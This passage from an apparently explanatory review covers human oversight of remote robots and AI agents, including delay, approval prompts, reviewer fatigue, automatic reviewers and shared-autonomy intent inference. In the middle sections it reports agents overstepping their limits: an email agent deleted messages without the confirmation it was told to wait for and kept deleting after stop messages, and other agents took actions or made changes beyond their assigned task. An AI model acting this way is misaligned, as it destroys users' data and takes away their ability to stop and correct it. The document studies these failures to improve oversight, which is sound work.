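A constant latency doesn't change the theorem's minimum rate, but it gives disturbances time to grow before anyone can respond. Suppose a bump adds at most 1 mm of error at each step, errors still double, and every correction relies on information that is $d$ steps old. The bumps that the controller doesn't yet know about can then produce an error of up to $2^d - 1$ mm, which is 7 mm for a delay of three steps and about a metre for ten. A wider channel would not reduce this error, because the information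 would still arrive $d$ steps late.

A cube on a table has a growth factor of 1. Since $\log_2 1 = 0$, the theorem's minimum is zero, and the operator can send corrections as slowly as they like. This is why move-and-wait works for Black's blocks and pegs. The theorem also fits an early result in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966), where operators who moved a simulated block into a hole didn't seem to do worse when they saw the scene only intermittently.

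Real robots aren't exactly linear, and people make mistakes when sending bits, so the theorem is more useful for explaining which tasks are possible than for predicting anyone's score. It also suggests handling fast corrections at one end of the link, where there is little delay.

### Guides at the operator's end

Rosenberg (1993), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance*, handled part of the task at the operator's end with virtual fixtures, which are computer-generated guides that the operator can see or feel on top of the remote scene. Rosenberg compares a fixture to a ruler, which lets a person draw a straight line without watching every millimetre. The operator feels the guide immediately, even when the picture is late, because the guide is generated at the operator's end.

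In the experiment, six people controlled a robot through a mechanical frame worn on the arm to move pegs between holes. Without a fixture, their performance fell by 36% with a delay of 250 milliseconds and by 44% at 450 milliseconds. With the most effective fixtures, the delays caused no measurable loss.

The test favoured the method in some ways. The software kept the peg level with the holes and pointing at the board, so people had to position it in only two dimensions. The fixtures were acrylic sheets standing in for computer-generated surfaces, and they felt crisper than any surface the force-feedback devices of the time could produce. An earlier study by Rosenberg had found that fixtures improved performance by up to 70% even without a delay, so their benefit is not limited to compensating for latency.

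For the coffee, the operator could put an invisible wall around the space above the laptop. Their hand would meet the wall as soon as they steered towards the laptop, even if the picture were half a second old. However, someone has to decide in advance where the wall goes, and update it if a colleague moves the laptop. The wall also blocks a cup with a lid, unless the designer thought of that exception, and it does nothing about someone else's hand appearing elsewhere on the table.

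An alternative is a predictive display, which shows the operator a simulation of the robot responding immediately while the real robot follows later. Rosenberg notes that this requires an accurate model of the remote scene, which limits it to simple tasks in places engineers already know well. A fixture requires less knowledge of the scene because it only has to represent the part of the task it guides.

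### Goals in place of motions

Supervisory control runs the fast feedback loop at the machine's end. McCandlish built an early version on a computer at MIT. An operator could steer a pair of simulated fingers directly or start one of three programs to grasp and lift a block, find the hole for it, or lower and release it. The results suggested that the programs helped when direct control was difficult.

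With the program that searched for the hole, the operator set the goal but gave up control over how the robot searched, which the programmer had already chosen. The program lowered the block to the ground and recorded its height, then repeatedly lifted the block, moved it to the right and lowered it again until it sank below the recorded height. This is a sensible way to find a hole with a block, but a robot that used it to find a clear place for a cup of coffee would spill the coffee.

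When people control something directly, they often enforce limits they never state. Someone steering the cup will see the laptop in the way and go around it without thinking of a rule about laptops. If they send only the instruction "put the cup beside the notebook", they have to remember the laptop beforehand or rely on whoever programmed the arm to have allowed for it. The same applies to moving slowly with a full cup and stopping for someone's hand.

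The operator also has fewer chances to correct the result. While one of McCandlish's programs was running, the operator could switch it off but could not steer. Over a slow link, switching it off is delayed as much as any other command. Supervisory control therefore removes many short waits but can let the machine do more before a correction arrives. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the machine's programs are reliable and its mistakes are reversible.

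### Software agents that outpace review

People usually direct software agents by supervisory control, in which they type a goal and the agent chooses the steps. The network may add only a fraction of a second of delay, but a person has to notice what the agent is doing, understand it and respond, which can take much longer than the action itself.

Approval prompts make the agent alternate between acting and waiting. If a task takes the agent 10 minutes of work and it stops for 40 approvals that take 30 seconds each, the task takes 30 minutes. The person's latency lengthens the task, but it doesn't let the agent continue before they respond.

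If the agent doesn't wait for review and acts faster than the person can check, the delay grows for as long as the agent keeps working, unlike the roughly constant delay of a radio link to a distant robot. Suppose the agent takes six actions a minute and the person can check two. After an hour, 240 actions are waiting for review, and the person won't reach the last of them for another two hours.

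An agent can also do a lot of damage before someone stops it. If it deletes five emails a second and its user takes 10 seconds to notice and send a message, it will already have deleted 50 emails. If the message has no effect and the user needs another 30 seconds to reach the computer, the total rises to 200.

Something like this happened to Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, who described it on X in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for confirmation before acting. It began deleting emails without waiting. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it kept deleting until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it there.

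Yue attributed the first failure to an inbox too large for the agent's working memory. When the software condensed the earlier conversation into a summary, it lost the instruction to wait. In that case, delay affected how much the agent deleted before Yue could intervene, but didn't cause it to start deleting.

The stop messages may have failed because the agent had not read them yet. Some agents read new messages only between steps or after finishing a batch of work, so a message can arrive on time and still wait in a queue. The agent might also have read the messages and carried on. A stop control that shuts down the program directly would work in either case, because it doesn't rely on the agent to read and obey a message.

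Even a stop control like that depends on someone noticing the problem. Designers can reduce the harm from late intervention by limiting how many emails an agent may delete per minute, or by having the agent move emails to a folder from which the user can restore them for 30 days. With the folder, a user who notices after an hour can still recover everything, but stopping the agent doesn't show it which deletions were wrong.

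## Workload: signals sent without attention

An approval prompt stays open until the person answers, so the answer can't come too late. But the person can still click "approve" without reading the prompt. How likely this is depends partly on workload, the mental and physical effort required to use an interface.

### Measuring workload

The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version they also go through all 15 pairs of these scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The overall score is

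$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating on scale $i$ and $w_i$ is the number of times the person picked that scale. Many researchers skip the weights and report the ratings alone.

People would probably report high mental demand after steering a full cup around a laptop with a joystick, and they would report low demand after clicking "approve" forty times. A low rating can mean either that the job was easy or that the person had stopped doing it. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers worked on three programming tasks with a coding agent, and half of them had a map of the project next to the chat window. The eight developers with the map gave median ratings of 2 for mental demand and 1 for effort, on scales from 0 to 6. All eight also acknowledged that they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them.

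The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire has no scale for boredom. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students, at least five a week. The tutors found the demands manageable but described the work as boring, tedious and repetitive.

Giving a person a second task can show how much attention an interface leaves free. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a person guiding a robot past some trees while counting the bullfinches nesting in them. If a new interface lets the person count more birds without slowing the robot, it demands less attention. The bird count doesn't show how well the person used the attention they gave the robot.

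A more direct test is to plant errors and count how many the overseer catches. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, along with tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often. They also point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate staff.

### How many agents one person can serve

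Olsen and Goodrich wanted to know how many robots one person could operate at once, a number they call fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the person needs to get it going again. Then

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a robot arm can deliver coffee by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. The fan-out is $9/1 + 1 = 10$, because the overseer can help nine other arms while the first works alone.

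This schedule leaves no slack, so it works only if the arms need help in strict rotation. If nine minutes and one minute are averages and the actual times vary randomly, several arms will sometimes need help at once. Under the standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times, each arm waits about two minutes per round, even though the overseer is idle 17% of the time.

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) discusses several delays that the simple formula leaves out. Besides waiting in a queue, a robot may wait because the overseer hasn't noticed that it needs help. The overseer also takes time to choose which robot to attend to next. After each switch, they have to rebuild their understanding of that robot's situation before deciding what to do. In the coffee example, the overseer has to work out again how full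 the cup is and where the laptop is.

If switching and catching up take another 30 seconds, the interaction time is 1.5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 7. An overseer who keeps all ten arms needs 15 minutes for each round, and each arm is idle for 4.5 of those minutes. The overseer can keep the arms moving by skipping the 30 seconds, but then answers without taking the cup or the laptop into account.

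One person seems able to oversee about ten robots if the robots can do much of the work alone. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea of such a limit on simulated robots that searched an area for targets. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that returns diminished after about eight robots, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) puts the limit in earlier work at eight to twelve. A person can oversee more robots by sending a single command to a whole group, but then robots in different states get the same instruction, such as arms with open cups and arms with closed ones.

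A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Halving the arms' speed doubles their neglect time and raises the fan-out to 19, but 19 slow arms deliver no more coffee than ten fast ones. Fan-out also depends on how the designer measures performance. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an arm that carries coffee straight towards the notebook is making progress even while it crosses the laptop. If the designer measures performance as progress towards the goal, the formula counts those seconds as time when the arm needed no attention.

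When several software agents share one person, their questions compete for that person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation, assuming that an agent can sometimes find the answer itself, even after it has asked. The best policy is to answer the most important question first if only the person can answer, each answer takes equally long, and the agents have no other work to do. With a good queue, the person avoids trivial questions but still has to read the ones they receive.

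### What people do with approval prompts

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review. Reviewers come to trust the agents' output too much, and repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex. Over time they may lose the skills needed to review. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

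Anthropic tested how well people review approval prompts in its own product, Claude Code, and published the results in August 2026 to support its switch to an automatic reviewer. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

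Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people working on real projects may be more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and fast clickers may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

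In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were fine, so the rate doesn't prove that people are careless. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, people reject 39% of the plans.

The two rates limit how much an answer can convey. As calculated earlier, an answer to a permission prompt carries at most about 0.19 bit on average. For a plan, the limit is

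$$-0.61\log_2 0.61 - 0.39\log_2 0.39 \approx 0.96 \text{ bit}$$

or about five times as much. These are ceilings because they measure how unpredictable the answer is, and some of that may have nothing to do with what the person wants. The mutual information between what the person wants, $X$, and the answer, $Y$, can also be written as

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The last term is how unpredictable a user's answer remains to someone who already knows what the user wants. If a user denies 3% of prompts at random, each answer has an entropy of 0.19 bits but carries no information about what the user wants.

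People's answers to permission prompts may carry far less information than the maximum. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and people deny 3% of all commands and 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Each answer would then carry about 0.0016 bit of information about whether the command is dangerous, compared with 0.08 bit from a perfect reviewer.

People reject Claude Code's plans more often than its individual commands, perhaps because a plan appears once and covers the whole task, so they read it more closely. But the plans may also miss what people want more often, so we can't tell from the rejection rates how much of the difference comes from attention.

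Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Rules written in advance

People could instead write rules before the agent starts, so that they consider each kind of action once, before they tire. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two other designs. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed it. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 overreached, such as by reading private messages, buying a lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

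The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

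| | Decide on every action | Automatic review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with rules blocked the least. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). It was also about 15 points lower than in the automatic-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

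Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

It is less clear why this group approved so much. Its prompts left out actions people had already ruled out with "never", so the remaining actions may have been easier to accept. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even with the actions that rules settled included, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% and 46% in the others. Perhaps people who have chosen "ask" feel they have already dealt with the risk. Participants reported a similar sense of control in all three groups.

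The choice of "ask" was often reasonable. Before the task, participants had judged two examples from each category. In 66 of the 140 cases, they judged the two differently, and 53 of these cases became "ask" rules. These people wanted exceptions, such as allowing the assistant to pay for the ride but not for the lounge, which a single rule for all spending couldn't express.

Private information was different, because "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions without stopping anything necessary. Still, participants could not know in advance what would happen that day, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

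Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, so approving one isn't always a mistake. One such action was calling the airport to confirm the flight. All 31 participants who were prompted about the call under their rules approved it, and some may have welcomed it. The study also involved no real money or data.

The group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach, which complicates the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but cutting the number to eleven didn't lead to better decisions.

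### Why repeated approval isn't a preference

Developers could try to reduce permission prompts by having agents learn from past answers. For example, an agent could stop asking about a kind of command that the user has approved twenty times. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

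About 48% of those 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another described generating code without reading any of it when a delivery was due in three hours. These are self-reports, and the low catch rate in Anthropic's test suggests that people may overstate how careful they are.

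The Anthropic figures also show how much a learner could overestimate the evidence from approvals. Suppose people always approve commands they want, and approve 86.4% of those they don't want. One approval then favors the conclusion that the person wants the command by only $1/0.864 \approx 1.16$ to 1. A learner that treats twenty approvals as independent multiplies twenty of these ratios together and gets about 19 to 1. But a person who has stopped reading will approve all twenty for the same reason. If 13.6% of people read every prompt and the rest read none, the ratio after twenty approvals is still only 1.16 to 1.

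But some approvals deserve more weight than others. In the survey, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. An approval is probably better evidence when the request was unusual enough to make the person stop and read it. A denial is harder to interpret, because the person may be rejecting one command or the whole approach.

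Even a careful approval only determines what the agent is allowed to do. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. It had permission to make those changes, though they weren't part of the task. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what it has been asked to do.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could get worse. If developers train an agent on approvals, and tired people approve whatever is quick to read, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans. These summaries and plans make careless approval easier, which adds more careless approvals to the training data. They present this loop as a possibility and haven't measured it in a deployed agent. The loop does follow from how training on approvals works, because reflexive and considered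 approvals give the agent the same reward.

### The case for an automatic reviewer

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%, and its performance didn't drop in long sessions. It missed only 6 of the 143 commands that the human testers caught. Using both the reviewer and the testers would have raised the total to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point.

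The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This evidence is weaker than the test because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

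The reviewer looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and it can compare an action with the request. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude was about to assign a role with full administrative control. The reviewer was able to catch the mismatch because the person had specified "read-only".

An automatic reviewer has no access to preferences that nobody has expressed. In Yan's second group, the model had been given the assigned task and correctly referred every overreaching action to the participants, who approved 46% of these actions. They split evenly on whether to add travel insurance for $12, with 22 of 44 in favour, so any single decision by the model would have gone against half of them.

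A reviewer could block the robot arm from dragging the cup through the laptop, since almost nobody wants that. But it can't account for the colleague being on a video call and not wanting an arm in front of the camera unless someone tells it or it can see the call.

This makes automatic review a good replacement for routine permission prompts, where people catch little and their answers convey almost nothing, but not for questions on which users differ, such as whether a plan is what they had in mind. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Mitchell and colleagues think people need regular practice to do this well, and suggest having overseers do some of the underlying work without AI.

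### Asking less often and showing more

Some prompts don't give even an attentive person enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever the script contains.

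One proposed remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo its own mistakes. The user reviews the actual changes once, at the end. Prompts remain for sensitive actions such as reading a password, because nobody can undo a read. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. A tired user might still miss the damage in a long list of changes.

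Chou and colleagues designed their project map to help with that kind of review. On a test of how well developers understood the features they had built, those with the map scored a median of 6.0 out of 16, about the same as the 5.5 for those who had only the chat. The map group seemed to understand better how the parts of the project fitted together, and they didn't slow down on later tasks as the others did. These differences are uncertain because each group had only eight people.

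Other designs try to make users pay attention. Some agents stop on banking or email sites unless the user is watching. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, point out that a person can watch without paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and requiring them to take breaks. Yan proposes that the agent use repeated answers to suggest a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. This avoids the problem Salerno and colleagues describe as long as the user reads the suggestion.

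Faas and colleagues changed their tutors' interface after two months. A new filter let the tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work less monotonous, and a page for sharing odd cases gave them a sense of community. But they still doubted that their comments made any difference. Redesigning the interface couldn't fix this, because the researchers had used the comments only once to change the assistant.

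## Shared autonomy: guessing intentions from a few inputs

Clicking "approve" takes almost no physical effort, but steering a robot arm takes a lot, because the arm can move in more ways than most hand controls can. To put down a cup, the arm has to bring its gripper to the right position and orientation, each of which takes three numbers to describe. Each of these six numbers is a degree of freedom. A joystick has two or three degrees of freedom, and a sip-and-puff device, which people who can't use their hands operate by breathing through a straw, has one.

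People make up for having too few inputs by switching modes. A joystick might move the gripper across the table in one mode and tilt the gripper in another. Someone with a one-dimensional device needs six modes to control all six degrees of freedom (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020, *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*). On the usual commercial sip-and-puff interface, the modes scroll past on a screen. The user puffs when the screen highlights the right one, then sips or puffs to move the arm back and forth (*Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface*, 2020).

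### The cost of switching modes

People using a robot arm spend about 18% of their task time switching modes, according to research by Laura Herlant and colleagues summarised in *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken, 2023). Three people who used a wheelchair-mounted arm every day told Herlant's team that they had to switch modes so often that they had stopped using the arm for basic tasks such as eating and relied on caregivers instead.

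In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team measured the effect of reducing operators' switching by comparing three control layouts for a mobile robot with two arms. In the first, the operator used hand controllers for every body part. In the second, software worked out the waist's movements from the positions the operator set for the head and hands. The third also let the operator move the robot's base and head by moving their own head, which a headset tracked. The table gives median times over 30 trials.

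| Task | Hand controllers only | Automatic waist | Automatic waist and headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot | 35.7 s | 26.7 s | 16.7 s |
| Wipe two areas of a table | 27.0 s | 19.3 s | 15.3 s |

The third layout cut the time by 53% on the first task and 43% on the second. Part of this reduction came from the headset, which gave the operator another input channel. Someone who can use only a sip-and-puff device can't add a headset, so any improvement has to come from software, as it did with the automatic waist.

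### Changing what the joystick does

Designers can avoid some mode switching by choosing better axes. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this without guessing what the user wants. Pushing the joystick forward moves the gripper in the direction it is pointing, and pushing sideways turns it. Eleven people without disabilities used this layout for kitchen tasks such as pouring cereal. They took 76.8 seconds on average, compared with 111.9 seconds with standard mode switching, and switched modes 7.4 times instead of 11.1.

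Another approach is to learn the controls from examples. A neural network is trained on recordings of the arm doing a task and learns to describe the arm's motion at each moment with two numbers. The person supplies those numbers with the joystick, and the network turns them into a full movement. If the recordings show pouring, one joystick direction might carry the cup and the other might tip it. But the person may be unable to command movements that weren't in the recordings.

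Wang and colleagues tested a system of this kind, and people took 126.8 seconds with it on average. It did about as well as the redesigned axes for moving a banana to a bowl, but was about two minutes slower for opening a cabinet. People can also struggle to keep up with controls whose meaning changes. Kronhardt and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which software suggested new joystick mappings to suit the situation. Participants switched modes less often, but they didn't finish sooner or report a lower workload, and many found the changes confusing. A later version showed the suggested movement as an arrow and let the user decide whether to adopt it. *Exploring AI-enhanced Shared Control for an Assistive Robotic Arm* (Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues, 2023) reports that this reduced time, mode switches and workload.

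### Inferring the goal

Most work on shared autonomy leaves the controls alone and tries to infer where the person is heading. The software starts with a list of candidate goals and a model of how people steer towards each one. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, use a model in which people usually make efficient movements but sometimes make poor ones:

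$$p(u \mid x, g) = e^{-\left(Q_g(x,u) - V_g(x)\right)}$$

This is the probability that someone with goal $g$ makes the input $u$ when the arm is in position $x$. $V_g(x)$ is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from there, and $Q_g(x,u)$ is the cost if the person first makes the input $u$. The difference is the extra cost of making that input, so a push in the wrong direction is unlikely but not impossible.

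The software then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each goal by how well that goal predicts the input and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p(g \mid u) = \frac{p(u \mid x, g)\,p(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(u \mid x, g')\,p(g')}$$

Suppose the coffee could go beside the notebook (A), on a tray (B) or on a shelf (C), and the robot considers all three equally likely. The person pushes the joystick in a direction that fits A twice as well as B and four times as well as C. The probabilities are now in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. A second push that fits the three goals in the same proportions multiplies them by 4, 2 and 1 again, which gives 16 : 4 : 1.

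| | Notebook (A) | Tray (B) | Shelf (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any input | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After one push | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| After two pushes | 16/21 | 4/21 | 1/21 |

The robot's uncertainty about the goal falls from 1.58 bits to 1.38 after the first push and to 0.96 after the second. The two rough pushes have conveyed about 0.6 bits in total, and the robot now assigns the notebook a 76% probability.

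The robot must leave its own movements out of this calculation. If it started towards the notebook and then counted that motion as evidence, it would grow more confident in whatever it had guessed first. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by having the robot update its guess only from the person's joystick inputs.

### Acting on an uncertain guess

Once the robot has a guess, it has to decide how much to help. One option is policy blending, the weighted average of the person's and the robot's commands, which the roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out in 2013:

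$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_a$$

Here $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_a$ is the command the robot would give for the most likely goal, and $\alpha$ is the robot's share. Gopinath and Argall (2020, *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*) kept $\alpha$ at zero until the most likely goal was 1.2 times as probable as it would be by chance, and raised it to a maximum of 0.7 when that ratio reached 1.4. With three goals, the robot reaches the maximum at a probability of about 0.47. After the first push towards the notebook, the probability is 0.57, so the robot would supply 70% of the command with a 3 in 7 chance of having the wrong goal.

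A more cautious robot may help too late. Javdani and colleagues asked people to use a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food with a fork. Their version of blending was confident enough to help for only 31% of the time, and it started helping after an average of 29.4 seconds. By then people had done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards.

Averaging can also turn two good plans into a bad one. If the person steers the coffee to the left of the laptop and the robot steers it to the right, the average of the two commands can take the cup over the laptop.

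Javdani and colleagues' alternative, which they first published in 2015 in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, doesn't commit to a single goal. The robot chooses the action $a$ with the lowest expected cost across all of them:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g p(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

Here $Q_g(x,u,a)$ is the remaining cost if $g$ is the goal, the person makes the input $u$ and the robot adds $a$. All three bites of food required the fork to point down, so the robot could turn it immediately. The 22 participants whose results counted succeeded more often and finished sooner with this method than with blending. Eight of them never had to switch modes. Blending was not reliably better than unassisted control in success, time or number of switches.

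However, the cost function in this experiment measured only distance to the goal. If the notebook, tray and shelf are all on the far side of the table, moving forward brings the robot closer to all three, and a robot using the same cost function would move forward even with a laptop in the way.

### Getting more from the next input

Some inputs reveal more about a goal than others. If the notebook is on the left and the tray is equally far away on the right, a forward push fits both equally well, but a sideways push could show which one the person wants.

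Gopinath and Argall used this idea to choose the control mode. Their software simulates a movement in both directions along each available axis and predicts how far the probabilities of the goals would separate. It then selects the mode with the greatest separation, so that the movement the person makes gives the robot the most information about their goal.

Eight people tested the method on a robot arm, using a joystick and a set of switches in a headrest. They could ask the software at any time to choose a mode for them. With the headrest, which could control only one dimension at a time, this help reduced the total number of button presses. With the joystick, the presses used to ask for help offset the presses saved. Tasks took about as long with the help as without it. People completed 148 of 160 trials with the help and 94 of 96 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Sometimes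 they switched out of the chosen mode without moving the arm, which gave the robot no information about their intentions.

Inputs can also mislead the robot because the person's body or the device has altered them. Someone using a sip-and-puff device may mean to puff hard and produce a soft puff, which is a different command. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, model these slips explicitly:

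$$p(a \mid \phi_m) \propto p(a) \sum_{\phi_i} p(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)\,p(\phi_i \mid a)$$

In this formula, $a$ is the action the person wants, $\phi_i$ is the breath they mean to make, and $\phi_m$ is the breath the device registers. The last factor accounts for people forgetting which breath triggers which action, and the factor before it accounts for people making a different breath from the one they intended. The researchers measured both for each user by showing them actions and breaths on a screen and recording what they did.

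Suppose a hard puff changes mode, a soft puff moves the cup, and the device registers a soft puff. From the cup's position, the software estimates a 90% chance that the person wants to change mode and a 10% chance that they want to move the cup. This person's puffs come out soft 20% of the time when they try to puff hard and 90% of the time when they try to puff softly. A slip therefore has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ and a real command to move has a weight of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so a slip is twice as likely.

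Ten people used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot along set routes. Without help, they made up to three times as many mode switches as necessary. When the software replaced apparent slips with the command it had inferred, they finished faster, succeeded more often and reported a lower workload. When it only blocked the apparent slips, they took longer than without help, because they had to stop and work out which command it would accept.

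These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had set the route and the software had access to the best next action. At a real table, a person might take the coffee on a detour that the software doesn't predict. If the software is confident enough in the direct route, it will treat the start of the detour as a slip and correct it.

### Intentions that are not on the list

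Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the candidates it starts with. If no candidate includes "not above the laptop", the robot can't infer that limit from any number of pushes. It will explain the pushes in some other way, and the explanation may be wrong.

Suppose the person wants the coffee beside the notebook and pushes left to go around the laptop, but the tray is also on the left. If each push fits the tray four times as well as the notebook, two pushes multiply the odds in favour of the tray by 16. The person's attempt to protect the laptop then leads the robot to pull the cup towards the tray. Adding a fourth candidate, "beside the notebook, but around the laptop", would help because it predicts the pushes as well as the tray does, and the person's next turn to the right would favour it.

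But each yes/no condition of this kind doubles the list. Three destinations and ten conditions make 3,072 candidates, and most of the conditions have no effect on the first few pushes.

Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, show what can happen when the user's goal is not one of the robot's candidates. They gave a robot arm two candidate goals, a notepad and a roll of tape, and a user tried to open a drawer next to the notepad. The robot inferred with high confidence that the user wanted the notepad. The user kept steering towards the drawer, the robot kept resisting, and the arm got stuck.

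The blending formula explains the deadlock. Suppose the person and the robot each give a command proportional to the distance from their own goal, $g^*$ for the person and $g$ for the robot. The commands cancel out at

$$s = \alpha g + (1-\alpha)g^*$$

If the goals are 20 cm apart and the robot's share is 0.6, the arm stops 12 cm from where the person wants it. To get closer, the person has to aim past their own goal.

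Recent systems try to infer intentions without a fixed list of candidates. *Casper* (2025) uses vision-language models, which are trained on images and text. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) updates the candidates as the situation changes and uses a language model to write the code that assists with each one. *I See What You Want* (2026) uses one model to describe a person's apparent mission in words, based on camera images from their teleoperation. When the person hands over control, a second model takes that description as its instruction and finishes the task.

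These systems could in principle represent an intention such as "put the coffee beside the notebook without passing over the laptop". In *I See What You Want*, though, the second model's only record of the person's intention is the written instruction, so it doesn't receive any limit that the instruction leaves out.

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes spoken instructions from the user, so it doesn't have to guess the goal. The robot makes the large movements by itself and asks the user to step in when it has to touch something, which is where such models tend to fail. The system succeeded more often than a robot working alone, and users reported less mental and physical effort than with ordinary teleoperation. However, a user who takes over only at contact has less opportunity to steer around the laptop on the way.

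### How much help people want

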